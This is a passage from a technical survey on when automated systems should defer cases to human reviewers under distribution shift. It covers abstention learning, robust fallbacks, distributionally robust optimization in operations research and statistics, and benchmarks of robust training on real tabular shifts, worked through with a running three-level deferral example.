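Here d measures the complexity of the policy class, D is the diameter of the set of states visited (the bound uses the average of Dⁿ), and σ limits how concentrated the distribution of states can be. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition, an adversary may choose the states and the 1/σ terms disappear.

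The same method earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2025) compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and makes all the decisions, so reward lost to an early mistake counts against the agent even if it does its best afterwards. The total shortfall in reward is of order L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ), so the average shortfall per step goes to zero as T grows.

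These rates are slow. If we ignore constants and the terms in brackets, an agent with one feature would ask on 3.2 percent of a million steps, and one with ten features on 53 percent. With ten features, it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to get down to 1 percent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could help a great deal.

The method replaces the forecast with a measure of similarity, which can also be wrong. If the danger of a spot on an X-ray rises abruptly at 3 millimetres, the measure must treat 3.0 and 3.1 millimetres as far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full set of features, but it must compute distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar cases perfectly. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy, so the method doesn't cover the tired reviewers described in earlier sections.

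### Abstaining under arbitrary covariate shift

A system may have many unlabelled cases from the new setting. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that such cases can make up for the lack of a forecast. Their learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases, then decides which deployment cases to answer. The inputs may change in any way, but the same function must determine the right answer in both settings.

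An example shows why the unlabelled cases matter. Suppose scans are abnormal when some measurement lies in an unknown interval, and every training scan is normal. The interval could lie in any gap between training scans. Deferring in every gap would mean deferring nearly everything, but answering "normal" everywhere would cause many errors if many new scans fell inside the interval. If the system has the new scans, even without labels, it can defer in any gap that contains more than k of them and answer "normal" elsewhere, so it makes at most k errors.

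Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with the first on the training cases but disagrees on many deployment cases, defers the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats. With n training cases, n deployment cases and a class of complexity d, the unreviewed failure rate in deployment plus the deferral rate on training inputs is at most of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. They proved that no method can do better in general.

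The deferral rate in deployment can exceed the rate on training inputs by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. For the earlier shift in shares, the deferral rate could therefore rise by up to 30 percentage points, the same increase that the general bound allowed for the failure rate.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead give each review a fixed cost c, as in Chow's rule, and each failure a cost of 1. Their method considers every classifier consistent with the training labels and chooses deferrals to minimize the worst loss that any of them could imply. The expected loss is at most

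c · TV + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.30, d = 10 and a million cases of each kind, the bound is about 0.03, nearly all of it from reviews. A tighter version counts only inputs that have become more than k times as common, and multiplies the second term by k. In the earlier shift, no level becomes three times as common, so with k = 3 the bound falls to about 0.001. Deferring is therefore needed mainly for inputs that training rarely or never covered.

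Both results assume that some classifier in the class is always right. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow for errors and for labels that change between training and deployment. Suppose the classifier with the lowest combined error in training and deployment is wrong on 0.1 percent of cases in each, and no classifier in the class has a lower training error. The bound on unreviewed failures is then 0.1% + 0.2%/η, plus a small learning error, where η is the permitted deferral rate on training inputs. To guarantee that failures stay within a 1.5 percent budget, η must be at least 14 percent. If the best classifier is wrong on 2.5 percent of cases, the bound exceeds the budget at any deferral rate.

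Computation was another obstacle. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms that stay efficient with many input variables, for basic classes such as linear classifiers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended efficient learning to richer classes by repeatedly removing regions that contain far more deployment cases than training cases. Their guarantee requires a known, well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian.

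*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses recordings of an expert to determine when an agent that takes many steps should stop. The recordings from the training environment include the expert's actions, but those from the new environment show only the states. The agent follows one policy that fits the training recordings and stops as soon as any of several "validator" policies that also fit them would act differently. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task. If K validators and the expert's policy were independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the expert would be the first to disagree with the agent would be at most 1/(K + 1). A game-theoretic argument extends this to an unknown expert.

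Their measure counts losses only until the agent stops. That suits a car that can pull over, but not a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

### Keeping a fallback

Another approach uses the forecast but limits the damage if it is wrong. Computer scientists call a rule consistent if it does well when the forecast is right, and robust if its loss stays limited however wrong the forecast is. In the standard ski rental example, renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs b, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. Renting for b − 1 days and then buying never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight.

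Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, give the skier a forecast distribution for the length of the season. Their rule finds the best day to buy under the forecast and waits another √b days. If the forecast gives little chance, at most 1/√b, that the season lasts beyond some earlier day, the rule counts the √b days from there instead. Compared with the best policy for the true distribution, the extra expected cost is of order

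min( √b · max(W, 1), b log b ),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, between the forecast and the truth.

With b = 10,000 and constants left out, the extra cost is 100 under a perfect forecast and 1,000 at a distance of 10. It levels off at about 92,000 once the distance reaches 920. The skier does not need to know the distance, so there is no radius to choose. A skier who did know it could limit the extra cost to b by buying on the first day whenever the forecast was too poor to use. Cui and Dinitz proved that any rule with an extra cost of order √b under a perfect forecast must risk an extra cost of order b log b under a bad forecast.

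A variant lets the skier choose a level of distrust λ between 0 and 1. Its cost is at most (1 + λ) times the total cost guaranteed by the first rule, and also at most (1 + 1/λ) times the cost of the best policy. At λ = 0.5, these factors are 1.5 and 3.

*Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in searching a sorted list. Its algorithm alternates between steps guided by the forecast and ordinary binary search near the ends of the remaining range. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the forecast's error. The paper also showed that reducing the forecast to a single best guess can make the search much slower. If an item is equally likely to be a quarter or three quarters of the way along the list, any single guess is far from at least one of those positions.

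For deferral, the fallback is again to send every case to a human. Suppose the three-level system will handle 10,000 cases, so its budget allows 150 unreviewed failures. It can follow the forecast until it reaches that limit, then defer every remaining case. If the forecast is right, the expected number of failures is 100, and the chance of reaching the limit is about two in a million. If the failure rate is instead 1.85 percent, the system reaches the limit after about 8,100 cases and defers the remaining 1,900. Either way it stays within budget, and nobody has to estimate how wrong the forecast is.

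This rule differs from ski rental in two ways. It works only if someone notices every failure promptly, whereas a skier always knows whether the season has ended. It also assumes that the system can switch to full human review at any time, as a skier can buy skis on any day, but a hospital with staff to review 5 percent of cases cannot suddenly review all of them. If the reviewers are already at capacity, the system would have to stop taking cases, so the fallback would be only as safe as leaving those patients to wait.

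## The record in operations research

Operations researchers have tested ambiguity sets on decisions such as how much stock to order, how to divide money among assets and how to route traffic. Their usual benchmark is sample average approximation, which picks the decision with the lowest average loss on unadjusted past data. This method is also called empirical optimization or empirical risk minimization.

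This method looks better on its own data than it turns out to be later. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, give a short proof. For a decision fixed in advance, the average cost in a random sample is right in expectation. But the decision that wins on the sample wins partly by luck, so

E[lowest sample cost] ≤ lowest true cost ≤ true cost of the chosen decision.

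Suppose a designer tests ten deferral rules on separate samples of 1,000 cases, and each rule has a true unreviewed failure rate of 1.5 percent. The rule that looks best will have an observed failure rate of about 0.9 percent on average. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. An ambiguity set might correct the estimate, improve the decision, or do both.

### Inventory

A newsvendor orders x copies before learning the demand, loses h on each unsold copy and b on each copy of unmet demand. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, and who guards against every distribution with those two values. This is Γ-minimax under another name. Demand takes the place of θ, and Γ contains every prior that meets two conditions on averages. Operations researchers call it a moment-based ambiguity set. Scarf's order is

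μ + (σ/2) · (√(b/h) − √(h/b)).

Suppose demand has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, each unsold copy costs 1 and each missing copy costs 99. Scarf's rule orders about 75 copies. In the worst distribution for that order, demand is about 49.5 with probability 99 percent and almost 100 with probability 1 percent. If demand is in fact close to normal, the best order is about 62, and Scarf's order has an expected cost of 24.6 instead of 13.3. More data would not help, because the rule still considers every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, also find the premise odd, since people rarely know two moments exactly and nothing else.

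Their own test compared a Wasserstein ball with a Burg entropy ball on the newsvendor problem. Burg entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with P and Q exchanged, so it allows new cases. Demand ran from 0 to 100 and followed either a binomial distribution centred on 50 or a geometric one concentrated on low values, and b and h were both 1. They drew samples of 50 and 500 and set each radius so that the ball would contain the true distribution with more than 95 percent probability.

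The worst case under Burg entropy had a large spike at a demand of 100, especially with the smaller sample. Under the binomial distribution, a demand of 100 has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Such a spike can arise because, with the usual radius formula and 101 possible demands, the ball contains distributions with up to 71 percent of their probability at 100 for 50 observations, and up to 12 percent for 500. The Wasserstein worst case was smooth and, for binomial demand, had one peak at high demand and one at low demand, as Gao and Kleywegt had expected.

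They compared worst-case distributions, not the cost of the resulting orders on new data. A more realistic worst case may not change the order. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, explain why. If demand can take any real value, the worst expected cost over a type-1 ball of radius ε is the sample average plus ε times the larger of b and h. The added term raises the cost estimate by the same amount for every order, so the order that is best on the sample is also best in the worst case, whatever the radius. When b equals h, the argument also works for demand between 0 and 100 unless the radius is very large.

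### Portfolios

In a portfolio, the extra term does depend on the decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated ten assets with normally distributed returns, where the assets with higher expected returns were also riskier. The investor minimized the expected loss plus ten times the average loss in the worst 20 percent of outcomes. With the ground metric they used, the worst case over a ball of radius ε is

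sample objective + 51 · ε · (largest share held in any one asset).

The 51 is 1 + 10/0.2. A larger radius therefore spreads the money more evenly, until each asset has 10 percent.

They used samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations and repeated each simulation 200 times. As the radius grew, the out-of-sample cost first fell and then rose. To choose a radius without knowing the true distribution, they either held out 20 percent of the data or used five-fold cross-validation. The resulting portfolios tended to have a lower out-of-sample cost than those from sample average approximation. The candidate radii included zero, so the procedure could choose sample average approximation whenever it did better on the validation data.

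The chosen radii shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data made them about ten times smaller. The general bound for ten assets would have allowed them to shrink only by a factor of 1.6.

Sample average approximation also predicted costs that were too low, especially with little data, while the robust method erred towards caution. The low predictions are easy to correct. In a further test, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn resampled the original data 50 times with replacement to find a fixed amount to add to the predicted cost, so that the prediction would be high enough 90 percent of the time, or 75 percent in a second version. Sample average approximation with this margin came close to both targets. The robust method, with a radius set in a similar way, gave a high enough prediction more often than required.

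### Constrained problems with a built-in shift

The portfolio simulations drew all their data from one distribution, but Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, trained on one distribution and tested on another. Their first problem was to route traffic through Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 junctions and 76 roads. In the training scenarios, the roads were faster than their nominal speeds. In the test scenarios, they were slower and had slightly less capacity.

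On the test scenarios, the robust plan had an average cost of 1.04 million, 46 percent less than the 1.92 million for sample average approximation. On the training scenarios, sample average approximation did better. The robust plan's radius of 17 was tuned by trial on validation data. The shift also suited the robust method, because conditions changed for the worse, which is what worst-case reasoning prepares for.

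The second problem was to link 50 points without loops at the lowest cost, where the cost depends on which pairs of links the plan uses. The robust method again did better on shifted data. In a larger test of ten problems at each of ten network densities, it did better on average at every density, but its advantage did not grow steadily as density increased.

These plans could use a fraction of a link, and that turns out to be important. In a simpler version with no limits on the possible costs, the exact worst case equals the sample cost plus

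√(radius) · Σ xᵢ²,

where xᵢ is the fraction of link i in the plan. A real network that joins 50 points without loops uses exactly 49 whole links, so the sum is 49 for every such network. The robust method and sample average approximation then choose the same network at any radius, just as they choose the same order for the newsvendor.

Villuendas and colleagues give a broader reason why plain empirical optimization often does well. Tight constraints leave few options, and with few options there is little room to overfit. If there are M options and costs lie between −B and B, then with probability 1 − α the option that is best on N cases has a true cost within

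2B · √(2 · log(2M/α) / N)

of the best possible.

The three-level system can act or defer at each level, so it has eight possible rules. With 1,000 cases, losses between 0 and 1 and α = 5 percent, the bound is 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take about 1.8 million cases. The bound is much too loose for a 1.5 percent budget because it doesn't account for how rare failures are, but the underlying point about few options still applies.

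*Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) tested a requirement that resembles a risk budget. A quadratic function with random coefficients had to stay within a limit at least 90 percent of the time. With a small radius, the chosen decision kept it within the limit only about 70 percent of the time on 100,000 new samples, so violations were three times as common as allowed. With a radius of 0.3 or more, the average over 20 runs was above 90 percent. The paper recommends making the radius as large as possible to improve out-of-sample performance. This advice doesn't account for what is lost in meeting the requirement, and a designer who applied it to a deferral system would send every case to a human.

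### Recent comparisons and real data

Two recent papers compare several ambiguity sets. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compares them for asset-liability management, in which a fund invests to cover future payments. Γ-minimax appears here again under other names. A mixture set resembles a list of priors and their mixtures, and a box set puts bounds on each probability. Both only reweight the scenarios in the data, while the Wasserstein set also allows scenarios that are not in the data.

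*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler sets for systems that need continuous steering. At each radius, it measures the ordinary policy's extra loss in the worst case and the robust policy's extra loss when the forecast is right. A designer needs both figures to judge whether protection against the first loss justifies accepting the second. But radii in different distances are not comparable, so plotting loss against radius cannot show which set is better. A fair comparison would choose the radii so that both robust policies have the same extra loss when the forecast is right.

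*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) argues that a Wasserstein set can give rare extreme events far too much weight, so its planning method adds a Kullback-Leibler term to the distance. In the three-level example, that term would exclude the unforeseen extreme level that raised the worst failure rate to 12.4 percent. The system would defer less, but it would have no protection if such cases did appear.

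River management comes closest to a test on historical data. In *Distributionally robust decision-making under ambiguity*, Yoshioka, Tsujimura and colleagues studied how much water to divert from a river, for instance to generate hydropower. They estimated a model of the river's flow from real measurements. They let the worst case depart from this model, with a penalty that grew with the divergence, instead of fixing a radius. They then tested the resulting rule on simulated flows, not on the real data. The Sioux Falls example likewise combines a real road network with simulated travel times.

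Yoshioka and colleagues list other applications, including reservoir operation and systems that combine hydro, wind and solar power, but this list is not evidence of lower costs. None of the studies described here reports field use.

### Better predictions and better decisions

Two theorems seem to conflict on whether robust methods are worth using. Robust methods do better when the criterion is the predicted cost, and sample average approximation does better when the criterion is the decision.

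Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, start from the risk of disappointment, which occurs when a decision's true expected cost exceeds its predicted cost. They require the probability of disappointment to shrink like exp(−rn) as the sample size n grows, whatever the true distribution. Among all predictions that meet this requirement, they look for the least pessimistic. With independent samples and a finite number of scenarios, there is exactly one answer. It is the worst expected cost over every Q with

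D(P̂‖Q) ≤ r,

where P̂ is the distribution of the sample and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This result is the basis for the paper's subtitle, *Distributionally Robust Optimization is Optimal*.

The sample comes first in this divergence, so the optimal set has the same form as the Burg entropy ball with the implausible spike. Its radius is much smaller, though, because the ball only has to make the predicted cost safe and does not have to contain the true distribution. If exp(−rn) is 5 percent and n is 50, then r is 0.06, and the most probability that can move to a demand of 100 is about 6 percent instead of 71 percent. The guarantee is for large samples, so the risk of disappointment with 50 observations could be above 5 percent.

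The guarantee holds at any sample size for the failure rate of a single deferral rule fixed in advance. Suppose the three-level system fails without review on 1 percent of held-out cases, and the designers accept a 5 percent risk of disappointment.

| Held-out cases | Unreviewed failures | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.98% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.26% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.08% |

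The prediction falls below the 1.5 percent budget after about 3,100 cases. But if those cases come from the clinic and the system then works in the emergency department, its true failure rate is 1.85 percent. The prediction happens to be high enough to cover that rate with 1,000 cases, but it is too low with 10,000. Collecting more cases at the clinic lowers it further, because the radius covers only sampling error, not the difference between the departments.

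Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, asks instead how good the decision is. Suppose the decision is a single number x and the best choice is x\*. If the expected cost is smooth, the loss from a small error is roughly proportional to (x − x\*)². Sample average approximation has a random error with a mean of about zero and a variance of v/n. A robust method with a small radius has almost the same random error plus a fixed push, λK, where λ grows with the radius and K depends on the problem. The average squared errors are

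- v/n for sample average approximation
- v/n + λ²K² for the robust method.

The robust method therefore cannot do better, and it does equally well only if the push is negligible. In the newsvendor problem, K is zero. Lam proves that the same holds for any measure that penalizes large losses more than proportionally, so the robust method does not make bad outcomes rarer to compensate for a worse average. The theorem covers f-divergence balls, type-1 Wasserstein balls with convex costs, and common forms of regularization.

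The theorem requires independent data from the deployment distribution, a smooth problem, a radius that shrinks to zero, and a sample that is large compared with the number of decision variables. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's better portfolios do not contradict it, because the small terms it neglects can matter with ten assets and as few as 30 observations.

If a shift moves the best decision in deployment away from x\* by Δ, the average squared errors become v/n + Δ² and, for the robust method, v/n + (Δ − λK)². The robust method then has the smaller error if its push, λK, is in the same direction as the shift and less than twice as large. It did better in the traffic test because the robust plan allowed for slower roads and the roads did become slower. If the roads had become faster, the same push would have made the plan worse. More data from the old distribution cannot be used to find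 the direction of the shift.

### Abrupt losses and rare failures

Lam's argument depends on small errors having small consequences. With only three risk levels and no lotteries, a deferral rule cannot be slightly wrong, because either all middle cases go to humans or none do. A small radius usually leaves the rule unchanged. In the three-level example, a chi-square ball has no effect up to a radius of 0.0025, and then the share of cases under review jumps from 5 to 20 percent. The portfolio investor could look for the radius at which costs stopped falling, but a designer with three levels has only a few rules and might as well compare them directly. A continuous risk score makes the choice more gradual, but the loss still jumps at the threshold. Villuendas and colleagues' theorem extending their bound to shifted data therefore does not apply, because it assumes that losses change gradually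 as a case changes.

Designers who set a risk budget also promise a particular failure rate, so the prediction matters at least as much as the decision. A Kullback-Leibler ball, like the robust conformal threshold, amounts to a stricter budget, so for deferral it is only a way to choose a safety margin. For a designer who expects no shift, the most relevant result is probably the portfolio test in which sample average approximation with a margin met its reliability targets.

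Rare failures make the worst case hard to estimate for some ambiguity sets. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, showed that the difficulty depends on how fast the divergence's function f grows. For Kullback-Leibler and chi-square, a designer can calculate in advance how many samples are enough for any forecast distribution. For total variation and other divergences whose f grows more slowly, no fixed number of samples is enough for every forecast distribution if the set contains only distributions that reweight cases the forecast allows.

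A total variation ball with a radius of 0.1 shows why. The worst-case failure rate is just over 10 percent if failures have a probability of one in a million, but zero if they are impossible. A sample of 1,000 cases will almost never tell the two apart. Li fixes this by letting the ball include new cases, which makes the worst-case rate about 10 percent in both situations. The estimate is then stable, but only because it assumes that failures are possible even if the forecast rules them out.

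Choosing the radius by validation, which worked for portfolios, needs far more data when failures are rare. Holding out 20 percent of 1,000 cases gives 200 for validation, and a 1.5 percent budget allows three failures among them. A rule with a true failure rate of 1.85 percent would pass that test about half the time. With 5,000 held-out cases, it would pass about 4 percent of the time if those cases come from the emergency department. If they come from the clinic, where the rule's failure rate is 1 percent, it will almost certainly pass.

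## The record in statistics and on measured shifts

Statisticians have used Γ-minimax mainly for estimation, and they usually judge an estimator by its average squared error. The standard test problem is estimating a bounded normal mean. Suppose an audit of about 400 middle cases at a new hospital estimates θ, the true difference between the failure rate there and the forecast. The estimate X is roughly normal with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

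| What the designers assume about θ | Estimate | Largest average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | X | 1 |
| Its average square is at most 1 | X/2 | 0.50 |
| It lies between −1 and 1 | tanh(X) | 0.45 |
| It lies between −1 and 1, and its prior is symmetric with a single peak at zero | X/4 | 0.25 |

The average squared error of an estimate cX is c² + (1 − c)² · E[θ²]. If E[θ²] is at most 1, the worst case is smallest at c = 1/2. No other kind of estimate does better, because X/2 is also the Bayes rule for a normal prior with variance 1. A symmetric prior with a single peak is a mixture of uniform distributions centred on zero, so on this range E[θ²] is at most 1/3 and the best choice of c is 1/4. (A nonlinear estimate could do slightly better in that row.)

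All these gains depend on the assumptions. If the true difference is 3 points, X/4 has an average squared error of 5.1, while X's is still 1.

Wavelet shrinkage applies the same reasoning to noisy signals and images. A wavelet transform turns a signal into a list of coefficients, most of them near zero, and shrinking the small ones removes noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and Γ contains every prior under which 90 percent of coefficients are exactly zero and the rest have a symmetric distribution between −2 and 2. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 percent at −2 and 2. Its Bayes rule, which is the Γ-minimax rule, has a worst average squared error of about 0.25, compared with 0.49 for a simpler rule that sets measured coefficients between −2 and 2 to zero and keeps the others unchanged. But the Γ-minimax rule never returns a value above 2, so if a sharp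 edge in an image produces a true coefficient of 5, its squared error is about 9, compared with about 1 for the simpler rule.

Few statisticians use Γ-minimax even now, probably in part because it is hard to compute. With a bound of 1 on θ, the least favourable prior has only two points, but wider bounds require more, and statisticians have to find them numerically. Qiu and Luedtke's *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, which defines Γ by conditions on averages, made the computation easier. Their method adds candidate distributions step by step and can use a neural network as the estimator. They applied it to estimating entropy and to predicting how many new species further sampling would find. A lack of software is no longer much of an obstacle to using ambiguity balls either, since Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, released an open-source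 library with 79 robust methods for regression and classification.

Choosing Γ is harder to automate. In the audit example, assuming a single peak at zero nearly halves the worst error, but a designer cannot confirm that assumption from one audit. A designer willing to defend it may be just as willing to name a single prior, which would make Γ-minimax unnecessary. Weaker assumptions reduce the worst error by less and leave the designer open to the criticism of being too pessimistic.

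### Treatment choice

A doctor who treats a patient when the predicted risk of illness exceeds a threshold makes nearly the same decision as a system choosing whether to defer. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) studies what happens when both the prediction and the threshold may be wrong.

In their model, an untreated patient has a welfare of 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. A treated patient has a welfare of U either way, so treatment is better when the probability of illness exceeds 1 − U. This is Chow's rule if we replace treatment with review and illness with failure, and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. A review cost of 100 and a failure cost of 1,000 correspond to U = 0.9 and a threshold of 10 percent.

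A doctor who knows nothing about the probability can still limit regret. Treating everyone has a regret of at most 1 − U, and treating no one has a regret of at most U. Using data with the wrong threshold can lead to a higher maximum regret. Suppose two groups of equal size have correct thresholds of 10 and 90 percent. Using a 50 percent threshold for both groups has a maximum regret of 0.4, even with perfect predictions, while treating everyone in the first group and no one in the second has a maximum regret of 0.1.

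Dominitz and Manski then calculated maximum regret for four equally large groups with correct thresholds of 90, 70, 30 and 10 percent. The true probability of illness in each group could be any multiple of 5 percent. These are the results with unlimited data:

| Prediction model | Best single threshold | Correct threshold for each group | Correct thresholds, and risk never falls from one group to the next |
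|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rate for each group | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit curve | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Straight line | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Overall rate for everyone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Ignoring the data has a maximum regret of 0.20. With a single threshold, every model does worse. With the correct thresholds, the three misspecified models still do no better than ignoring the data, unless the doctor also knows that risk never falls from one group to the next. The last column is the most relevant to deferral if the system's risk score at least ranks the levels correctly. A misspecified model then does much less harm, as long as groups with different stakes have their own thresholds.

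A misspecified model can also work better with a threshold that would be wrong for a correct model. In another of their examples, the correct threshold is 50 percent for all four groups, risk never falls from one group to the next, and the doctor knows only the overall rate. Using 50 percent for every group gives a maximum regret of 0.25. Thresholds of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent reduce it to 0.08, because they compensate for the model's failure to separate safer groups from riskier ones.

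With 40 patients instead of unlimited data, the results were mostly similar, but maximum regret was sometimes lower. For the logit curve with a single threshold, it fell from 0.43 to 0.32. Regret can fall with less data because more data makes a rule with a bad threshold more consistently wrong. Suppose the true risk in a group is 15 percent and the doctor treats above a threshold of 10 percent when 50 percent would be correct. With unlimited data, the doctor always makes the wrong choice and treats the group. With data on ten patients from that group, the doctor treats it only 46 percent of the time, because the observed rate is often 10 percent or lower.

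### When a ball changes the estimate

An ambiguity ball can change a system's estimate, the error it expects, or both. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) found that the two kinds of ball differ sharply in which of these they change. A Kalman filter tracks something that changes over time, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. In their one-step example, the signal x has variance 1 and the measurement y adds independent noise with variance 0.1. The best estimate of x under the forecast is y/1.1, or about 0.91y, with an average squared error of about 0.091.

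With a Kullback-Leibler ball around a normal forecast, the best estimate remains 0.91y at any radius. To see why, let v be the forecast variance of x around the estimate, and suppose an adversary wants to add Δ to the average squared error. Shifting x away from the estimate has a divergence of Δ/(2v). Spreading x more widely around the estimate has a divergence of only

½ · [Δ/v − log(1 + Δ/v)].

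Spreading therefore always uses less of the radius, and it leaves the average of x for each y unchanged. That average is the best estimate under squared error, so the estimate does not change either. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case error rises by 77 percent, to about 0.16, but the system still reports 0.91y.

In a Wasserstein ball, the most damaging shift moves x and y in opposite directions, which weakens the relation between them. If the estimate is ay and the type-2 radius is ρ, the square root of the worst-case error is

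√(1 − 2a + 1.1a²) + ρ · √(1 + a²).

The second term grows with a, so relying less on the measurement reduces that term. The best value of a falls to about 0.82 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.72 at ρ = 1, and approaches zero as the radius grows.

In the newsvendor problem, the Wasserstein ball was the one that left the decision unchanged, so neither kind of ball is more cautious in general. A ball that leaves the estimate unchanged can still affect deferral. If the system defers to a human whenever its expected error exceeds a limit, the Kullback-Leibler ball makes it defer more often.

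### Shifts found in real data

All the shifts in these examples were hypothetical. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, collected natural shifts from tabular data sets, such as census records from different US states. By its 2025 revision, the study covered eight data sets, 172 pairs of training and target distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations.

The most common shifts were in outcomes given the inputs, rather than in the inputs. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk on the same project, Namkoong reported that such changes were the main cause in 80 percent of 169 pairs where performance dropped significantly. This figure doesn't estimate how common they are in general, because the researchers chose the data sets and counted only pairs with a significant drop. It is still a problem for methods that assume covariate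 shift, including the budget calculations that rely on each level's failure rate.

A missing input can cause such shifts. A model trained in California did poorly in Puerto Rico partly because its inputs didn't include the languages people spoke, which affect employment and income differently in the two places. Adding language to the inputs improved the model's performance in Puerto Rico.

To separate the two kinds of shift, Namkoong and colleagues compare the model's loss in the two places on a shared mix of inputs, all reasonably common in both. A classifier supplies the weights that produce this mix, as in Ai and Ren's method. Any remaining difference in loss comes from a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

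Suppose the three-level system moves from the clinic to the emergency department, and its failure rate on middle cases also rises from 4 to 6 percent. The unreviewed failure rate then rises from 1.0 to 2.65 percent. To separate the effects of the new case mix and the higher failure rate on middle cases, both places can be compared on a shared mix. This mix weights each level in proportion to p · q/(p + q), where p and q are the level's shares in the two places, and has 68.4 percent low, 24.2 percent middle and 7.4 percent high cases. On this mix, the clinic's failure rates give 1.31 percent overall and the emergency department's give 1.80 percent. The higher failure rate on middle cases therefore accounts for about 0.48 points of the increase, and the change in case mix accounts for the other 1.17. Reweighting old cases can correct for the change in case mix, but correcting for the change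 in failure rate requires new labels or better inputs.

On these natural shifts, robust training did no better than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that performance depended more on the type of model and how its settings were chosen than on the ambiguity set or its radius. According to Namkoong, robust methods were unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which is close to what they are designed to improve.

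The assumed worst cases also did not resemble the real target states. When the researchers trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback-Leibler ball, accuracy improved in the worst of the 50 states but fell a lot across the states overall.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), another large comparison, concluded that raising accuracy on the original distribution was likely to raise it under shift as well. This suggests that ordinary accuracy is the better target. Namkoong found this relation between the two accuracies only where changes in inputs dominated. Where outcomes change, a model's accuracy on the original distribution is a much weaker guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

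### Robust training with better-chosen sets

Robust training does better in more recent results when the ambiguity set reflects a specific kind of shift. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapted TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples in it, by adjusting only 0.016 percent of its parameters. One version of their method clusters the training cases and guards against every mixture of the clusters. The other guards against mixtures of predictions based on different subsets of the data, and against small changes in the inputs.

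On five standard data sets, average accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.9 percent to 72.6 percent with the first version. Training the same few parameters in the ordinary way gave 47.3 percent, so the gain came from the robust objective. The results were less uniform when Kim and colleagues trained on income data from one US state and tested on another:

| Training and test states | TabPFN, worst group | Mixtures of groups | Mixtures of predictions |
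|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Both versions raised the average over the three transfers but made the second one worse. Four of five earlier robust methods in the same comparison had a lower average than XGBoost, an ordinary tree-based model.

These gains do not directly contradict the finding that robust training is no better, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues defined each test group by both an attribute and the correct answer. A model that rarely predicts the less common answer does badly in some of those groups, so part of the improvement may come from predicting that answer more often. A designer could get some of the same improvement by moving the threshold for predicting it.

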